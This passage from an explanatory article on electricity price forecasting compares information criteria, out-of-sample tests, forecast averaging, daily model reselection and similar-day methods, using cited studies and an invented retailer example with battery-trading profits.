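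Such changes are plausible for electricity. In the German results described earlier, the older neural network beat LEAR before and during the energy crisis but not in the year after it. Cai, Li and Wang (2025), in *Electricity Market Predictability*, compared 15 individual models and four combinations for daily price changes in Singapore. Every model significantly beat simple benchmarks at the 1% level, but the gains came mostly in periods of rising prices, high volatility and unusual geopolitical risk.

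The fluctuation test requires the forecaster to choose a window length, $m$. A short window can locate a change more precisely but averages out less noise. Even a clear result describes only the past, so the forecaster still has to judge whether the latest ranking will last.

### Significant gains and useful gains

A tiny gain in accuracy can be statistically significant when two models make very similar forecasts. Suppose a revised model lowers the mean absolute error from €12.00 to €11.95, and the daily differential has a standard deviation of €0.50 because the forecasts are almost the same. Over 730 uncorrelated days, the test statistic is 2.70 and the p-value is 0.007. In the main example, the gain is ten times larger, but the p-value is 0.066 after the correction for correlation.

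The confidence interval runs from about €0.01 to €0.09 for the small gain and from −€0.03 to €1.03 for the larger one. The small gain is almost certainly both real and unimportant. The larger gain could be worth having, and a forecaster who can easily switch models might reasonably do so.

A gain in accuracy is useful if the benefit of better decisions exceeds its cost. The forecaster can simulate the decisions that each model would have led to and run the same test on the daily profits. A much better forecast score may hardly raise earnings, as in Lipiecki and Weron's battery trades. The simulated trades also have to be realistic. Cai and colleagues estimate that an investor would need a risk-free return of 77% to give up trading on one of their best models, but nobody can buy electricity on the spot market and simply hold it until the price rises.

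Lago and colleagues warn that a slightly better forecast may not justify the computing it requires. In *Electricity Price Forecasting*, the older neural network took about four and a half hours for the two-year German test, while the new models took between six seconds and six minutes. The shorter time helps a researcher who wants to try hundreds of settings. For a company that makes one forecast a day, four and a half hours over 730 days is only about 22 seconds per forecast, so speed would be a poor reason to switch.

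## How should information criteria and forecast tests be combined?

Information criteria work best for comparing similar models on the same data, while out-of-sample errors are better for comparing different kinds of model, or models in a changing market. A forecaster can use AIC or BIC to shortlist models within each class, rank the classes by their rolling forecast errors, and test the last few candidates on data not used in the earlier steps. Econometricians disagree about how much the out-of-sample steps add.

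### Which should decide?

Francis Diebold, who devised the Diebold–Mariano test with Roberto Mariano, argued in 2015 that researchers were misusing it to compare models by holding back part of their data and forecasting it. The test was meant for comparing forecasts, such as those a power company buys from two vendors without seeing their models. Diebold thought holding back data was a poor way to guard against overfitting, because methods that use the full sample make better use of the data. He still thought such comparisons were useful for showing how models performed during particular historical episodes.

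Choosing inputs by out-of-sample tests instead of AIC can lose a lot of information. Suppose an input truly lowers the variance of the forecast error by 1%, its effect is stable, and the forecaster has 730 days of data. The input is worth including, since estimating its coefficient adds only about 0.14% to the variance. AIC would include it about 90% of the time. If the forecaster instead predicts the second half of the data, re-estimating daily, and keeps the model with the lower squared error, the input is included about 78% of the time. Also requiring a Diebold–Mariano test to be significant at the 5% level reduces this to about 12%.

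*On the Selection of Forecasting Models* (Inoue and Kilian, 2006) supports using information criteria when the process is stable. Under suitable conditions, a criterion such as BIC eventually chooses the best forecasting model among the candidates as the data accumulate, even if all of them are wrong. Ranking the candidates by simulated out-of-sample errors still has some chance of choosing a needlessly large model, however much data there is. But if the process changes in a way that the models ignore, either method can choose a model that forecasts worse than another candidate.

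Electricity prices are rarely stable for long. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018) point out in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting* that criteria such as Akaike's were designed for stationary processes, and that there is little agreement on how to select models when shifts occur. Rolling forecast errors at least reveal a shift once it has begun to hurt the forecasts, whereas AIC gives the oldest and newest days equal weight. Rolling errors also work for neural networks, for which a parameter count is not useful.

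Information criteria can lose some of their advantage when all the candidate models are wrong, even if the process is stable. Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, simulated a process with four regimes, based on US output, and chose between two linear models. With 100 observations, selection by AIC gave a squared error 1.6% higher than selection by past forecast errors. With 200 observations, the two methods did equally well.

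Diebold's argument is strongest for a short list of regressions fitted to the same prices in a period when the market didn't change much. Out-of-sample errors deserve more weight if the market has changed, if the models have no reliable parameter count, or if the forecaster cares about something other than the likelihood. Comparisons of electricity price models usually meet Diebold's conditions only within one class of model.

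### Does a significance test improve the choice?

Many researchers keep the simpler model unless the larger one is significantly better. Costantini and Kunst tested this rule on simulated series of 50 and 100 observations, choosing between a one-lag autoregression and the same model with a moving-average term. They compared the rule with taking whichever model had the lower squared error over the second half of the data.

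With the usual critical values, the Diebold–Mariano test was too conservative and often kept the small model when the larger one would have forecast better. The Giacomini–White test had the same problem. Critical values simulated for nested models worked better, but AIC did about as well with far less computing.

The test did help in a design based on UK inflation. Requiring significance lowered the squared error from 0.183 to 0.181 with 100 observations and from 0.191 to 0.183 with 200. Costantini and Kunst call this a deterioration in their conclusion, but their table shows an improvement. However, always using the simpler class of model would have given 0.174 and 0.183, so any rule that favoured the simpler class would have looked good. Across all their designs, they found no systematic gain from adding a significance test.

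A p-value above 0.05 is a weak reason to reject the more accurate model. The size of the difference in accuracy and the cost of running each model matter more.

### A procedure

1. **Choose the error measure and the benchmark.** They should follow from the decision that the forecast will inform. Choosing them later makes it tempting to pick the measure that suits a favourite model.
2. **Set aside the test data.** This should be the latest year or more, and it should play no part in the steps before the final test.
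3. **Shorten the list within each class.** Use AIC for models with a reliable parameter count, on the same days and the same price scale. Keep those within about 10 points of the best, because over 730 days a 10-point difference corresponds to forecast errors only about 0.7% larger. BIC is an alternative for someone who wants fewer inputs. Keep one small model whatever its score, as a safeguard against changes in the market.
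4. **Rank the remaining models by rolling errors on validation data.** Models without a usable AIC enter here.
5. **Test two or three finalists once.** If the forecaster changes a model after seeing the test errors, those days become validation data and a new test period is needed.
6. **Report both kinds of evidence.** Give the AIC and BIC differences, the errors for each year, and a confidence interval for the difference in accuracy.
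7. **Prefer the smaller model if the finalists are about equally accurate.** It is usually cheaper to run and easier to repair.

A shorter list of candidate models saves computing time and may not reduce accuracy. *Wielding Occam's razor* (Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2022) used a small-sample version of AIC to choose models for 50,045 monthly series. Allowing ARIMA models up to eight lag terms instead of four raised the number of candidates from 70 to 495, the average scaled error from 0.931 to 0.941, and computing time from 4 to 255 seconds per series. The series weren't electricity prices and the forecasts ran up to 18 months ahead, so the best list length for day-ahead prices may differ.

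When two methods perform equally well on average, Petropoulos and colleagues also recommend the one that takes less computation. They point out that validation requires fitting every model at least twice.

### An example with four models

In this invented example, a retailer wants to predict the 7 p.m. price and cares about absolute errors. It has five years of data and uses the first two as the initial calibration window, the third for validation, and the last two for testing. The benchmark forecast is the 7 p.m. price a week earlier.

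The retailer considers a small ARX model, a large one that adds fuel prices and more past prices, a regime-switching version of the small model, and a neural network. It calculates AIC and BIC on the first two years.

| Model | Parameters | AIC, compared with small ARX | BIC, compared with small ARX | Mean absolute error, validation (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ARX | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Large ARX | 20 | −96 | −41 | 10.3 |
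| Regime-switching | 18 | unreliable | unreliable | 10.4 |
| Neural network | 27,224 | unusable | unusable | 9.5 |

The large ARX model has clearly better AIC and BIC values than the small one but a higher validation error. The retailer knows the error is higher only because it kept the small model as a safeguard.

The retailer first checks that both ARX models use the same 730 days and the same transformation, and finds no mistake. It then checks whether the error measure explains the disagreement. The large model's AIC advantage of 96 points over 730 days implies a gain in log score of $96/(2\times730)$, or 0.066 per day. If the large model had achieved roughly this gain in the validation year, AIC's ranking would have been correct for the predicted distribution, and the retailer could have attributed the disagreement to its interest in absolute errors. But the large model's log score was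 0.04 per day worse, so the disagreement must have another cause.

The small model's absolute error was €0.30 lower, with a standard error of €0.31. This difference could be due to chance and is no evidence that the small model is better. However, the AIC difference implied that the large model's errors would be about 6% smaller, a gain of €0.64. The actual result is €0.94 away from that, nearly three standard errors even after allowing for the noise in AIC, so something probably changed between the calibration window and the validation year.

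The retailer then plots the running total of the daily differences. For the first 200 days the large model is €0.60 better on average, much as AIC implied. Over the last 165 days it is €1.39 worse on average. The change coincides with a jump in the gas price, and a regression on recent data gives a much larger gas coefficient. Choosing the split by looking at the errors always exaggerates the change, so the gas price and the new coefficient are important evidence that the change is real.

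The large model seems to have the right inputs but outdated coefficients. The retailer re-estimates it on several short and long windows and averages the forecasts, which lowers the validation error to €9.70. This figure is a little too low, because the retailer came up with the fix after seeing the validation errors. The retailer chooses this version and the neural network as finalists, and decides in advance to test their average as well.

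| Forecast | Mean absolute error, test (€) |
|---|---|
| Price a week earlier | 21.0 |
| Small ARX | 10.4 |
| Large ARX, several windows | 9.9 |
| Neural network | 9.8 |
| Average of large ARX and network | 9.5 |

The network's lead over the large ARX model is €0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −€0.26 to €0.46. If the retailer wants a single model, the ARX is the sensible choice, since the network would probably gain it little. The average of the two models' forecasts is €0.40 better than the ARX model, with an interval from €0.22 to €0.58, so it may be worth running both. The retailer keeps re-estimating the chosen models with the newest prices for its live forecasts.

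### Averaging forecasts instead of choosing

The simplest average gives every forecast the same weight. This beats the better of two unbiased forecasts, by root mean square error, if

$$\frac{\text{RMSE of the worse forecast}}{\text{RMSE of the better forecast}}<\sqrt{3+\rho^2}-\rho ,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.8, the worse forecast's error can be up to 11% larger. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is 5%. A weaker model can thus improve the average if it makes different mistakes, but a much weaker one usually won't.

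Akaike weights use the AIC values instead. If $\Delta_i$ is model $i$'s AIC minus the lowest AIC on the list, its weight is

$$w_i=\frac{e^{-\Delta_i/2}}{\sum_j e^{-\Delta_j/2}} .$$

In the earlier example, where model B's AIC was 3.9 points lower than model A's, B gets 88% of the weight and A gets 12%.

With a long sample, Akaike weights often come close to choosing a single model. If two models have the same number of parameters and one has a 1% higher residual variance over 730 days, their AIC values differ by 7.3 points and the better-fitting model gets 97% of the weight. If their forecast errors have the same 1% difference in variance and a correlation of 0.8, combining the forecasts with Akaike weights lowers the error variance by only about 1% compared with the better model, while equal weights lower it by almost 10%. Akaike weights reflect the evidence about which model is closer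 to the truth, but not how far the two models' errors offset each other. They also require comparable AIC values, so they can't be used to combine an ARX model with a neural network.

A third option is to base the weights on past forecast errors. Bates and Granger suggested several such schemes in 1969. In a simple version, each weight is inversely proportional to the forecast's recent mean squared error, so forecasts with mean squared errors of 100 and 150 get weights of 60% and 40%. This works for any kind of model and adapts as performance changes, but a few price spikes can distort the weights.

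Bordignon, Bunn and colleagues (2011), in *Combining forecasts for electricity prices*, tested equally weighted averages of forecasts on the British prices that Nan and colleagues had studied. They used the same four kinds of model, plus a second regime-switching model estimated on the latest six months. The five forecasts give 26 possible averages of two or more. Bordignon and colleagues chose the best single model and the best average on a validation period, then compared the two on later days. They made 80 comparisons, one for each combination of five half-hours, four test periods (the whole test and three seasons) and four error measures.

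The chosen average beat the chosen single model in 79% of cases. In 160 Diebold–Mariano tests, using squared and absolute errors, the average was significantly better in 33% and the single model in about 1%. The table gives mean absolute errors, in pounds per megawatt-hour, for three of the half-hours over 125 test days.

| Half-hour | Chosen single model | Chosen average | Best single model in hindsight |
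|---|---|---|---|
| 2:30–3:00 a.m. | 1.76 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| 8:30–9:00 a.m. | 4.60 | 4.05 | 3.82 |
| 1:30–2:00 p.m. | 12.15 | 10.39 | 9.82 |

The main benefit of averaging forecasts was protection against choosing a bad model. Bordignon and colleagues found that, in hindsight, the best average had a lower error than the best single model in 76% of cases, but the difference was significant in only 9% of the tests. The worst performer was always a single model. For early-morning prices, selection by squared error picked the time-varying model, which was the worst of the five.

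Averaging can also be less accurate than using a single good model. In the early afternoon, selection by squared error picked the model that turned out to be best, with an error of 523, while the chosen average had an error of 720.

The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the 80 comparisons reuse the same days and each seasonal choice was based on only 20 validation days. The seasonal pattern also came from the whole dataset, including the test days, though this affected every forecast alike. Weights based on past errors gave very similar results. Averaging all five models worked about as well as averaging a selected subset only when the weights were based on past errors, presumably because equal weights gave too much influence to the weakest models.

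### Choosing a new model every day

A forecaster can repeat the selection whenever new prices arrive instead of averaging. Billé, Del Grosso and colleagues (2020) did this for northern Italy in *Day-ahead Electricity Price Forecasting by Iterative Model Selections*. Every day, they used AIC on the latest 730 days to choose a model for each hour from 49 combinations of one to seven autoregressive terms and one to seven moving-average terms. They tested the forecasts on prices from 2017 and 2018.

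| Model | Average root mean square error (€/MWh) |
|---|---|
| Calendar variables only, lags reselected daily | 8.526 |
| All inputs, seven lags of each kind every day | 7.856 |
| All inputs, lags reselected daily | 7.862 |
| As above, with slowly fading shocks | 7.821 |
| All inputs, lags reselected daily, changing volatility | 7.820 |

The other inputs, which included demand, renewable output, gas prices and imports, lowered the error by 8%. Reselecting the lags made almost no difference. It lowered the error in 14 of the 24 hours and raised it in 10, and the average error was marginally higher than with seven lags every day. These figures give little support for reselecting the lags, although Billé and colleagues conclude that a flexible structure is important.

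A likely reason is that a few unnecessary lags do little harm with so much data. Eight extra coefficients estimated from 730 days raise the expected squared error by about 1%, and reselecting the model each day adds error because the choice varies with the data. Daily reselection may be more useful when the candidate models differ in more than their lags.

The assumed error distribution mattered far more. Most volatility models had errors of about €8, but one with a skewed generalised error distribution reached €16. Errors this large suggest that the estimation sometimes failed. A forecaster would notice this from rolling forecasts but might miss it in a table of AIC values.

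### Similar days, and forecasts that earn money

Serafin and Nitka select the data instead of the model. Their method, Autoregressive Hybrid Nearest Neighbors (ARHNN), estimates an ARX model on past days that resemble the day to be forecast:

1. For each day in a validation window, measure how similar every earlier day was in its recent prices, expected demand minus wind and solar output, and fuel and carbon costs.
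2. Estimate the ARX model on the $k$ most similar days, for many values of $k$, and note which value gave the smallest error.
3. For tomorrow's price, make one forecast with each of the noted values of $k$, and average them.

AIC can't choose $k$, because each value uses a different set of days. Past forecast errors can.

The method had the lowest root mean square error in 11 of 12 cases (three markets in each year from 2021 to 2024). In Germany, its error was 8% to 23% lower than that of a single 728-day window and 2% to 5% lower than that of the six-window average described earlier. A simplified version that always uses the 182 most similar days and skips the averaging ran more than 500 times faster and beat the six-window average in 10 of the 12 cases.

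Serafin and Nitka also simulated a battery that buys power in one hour and sells it in another. It loses 10% of the energy when charging and 10% when discharging, and trades only if the forecast profit covers a cost of 50 euros or dollars. ARHNN didn't earn the most in any of the 12 cases, though its performance looks less poor when the yearly profits are added up.

| Forecast | Germany (€) | Spain (€) | New England ($) |
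|---|---|---|---|
| 728-day window | 55,331 | 9,573 | 2,424 |
| Average of six windows | 58,058 | 11,165 | 2,724 |
| Average of all windows | 57,284 | 11,707 | 2,636 |
| ARHNN | 57,918 | 11,250 | 2,938 |
| 182 most similar days | 58,282 | 9,584 | 2,574 |
| *Perfect foresight* | *74,106* | *20,500* | *6,852* |

Over four years, ARHNN produced the highest simulated profit in New England and came within 1% of the highest in Germany. In Spain, its profit was 4% lower than that from the average of all windows. The most profitable forecast changed from year to year, so one year of simulated profits is a poor basis for choosing a forecast.

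A more accurate forecast doesn't always earn more, partly because the battery's profit depends on the gap between two prices. Even a large price error costs the operator nothing if the battery would have charged and discharged in the same hours anyway, but a small error in the timing of the evening peak could cost much more. A battery operator should therefore rank the shortlisted models by simulated profit over several years, and use the price errors to find out where each forecast goes wrong.
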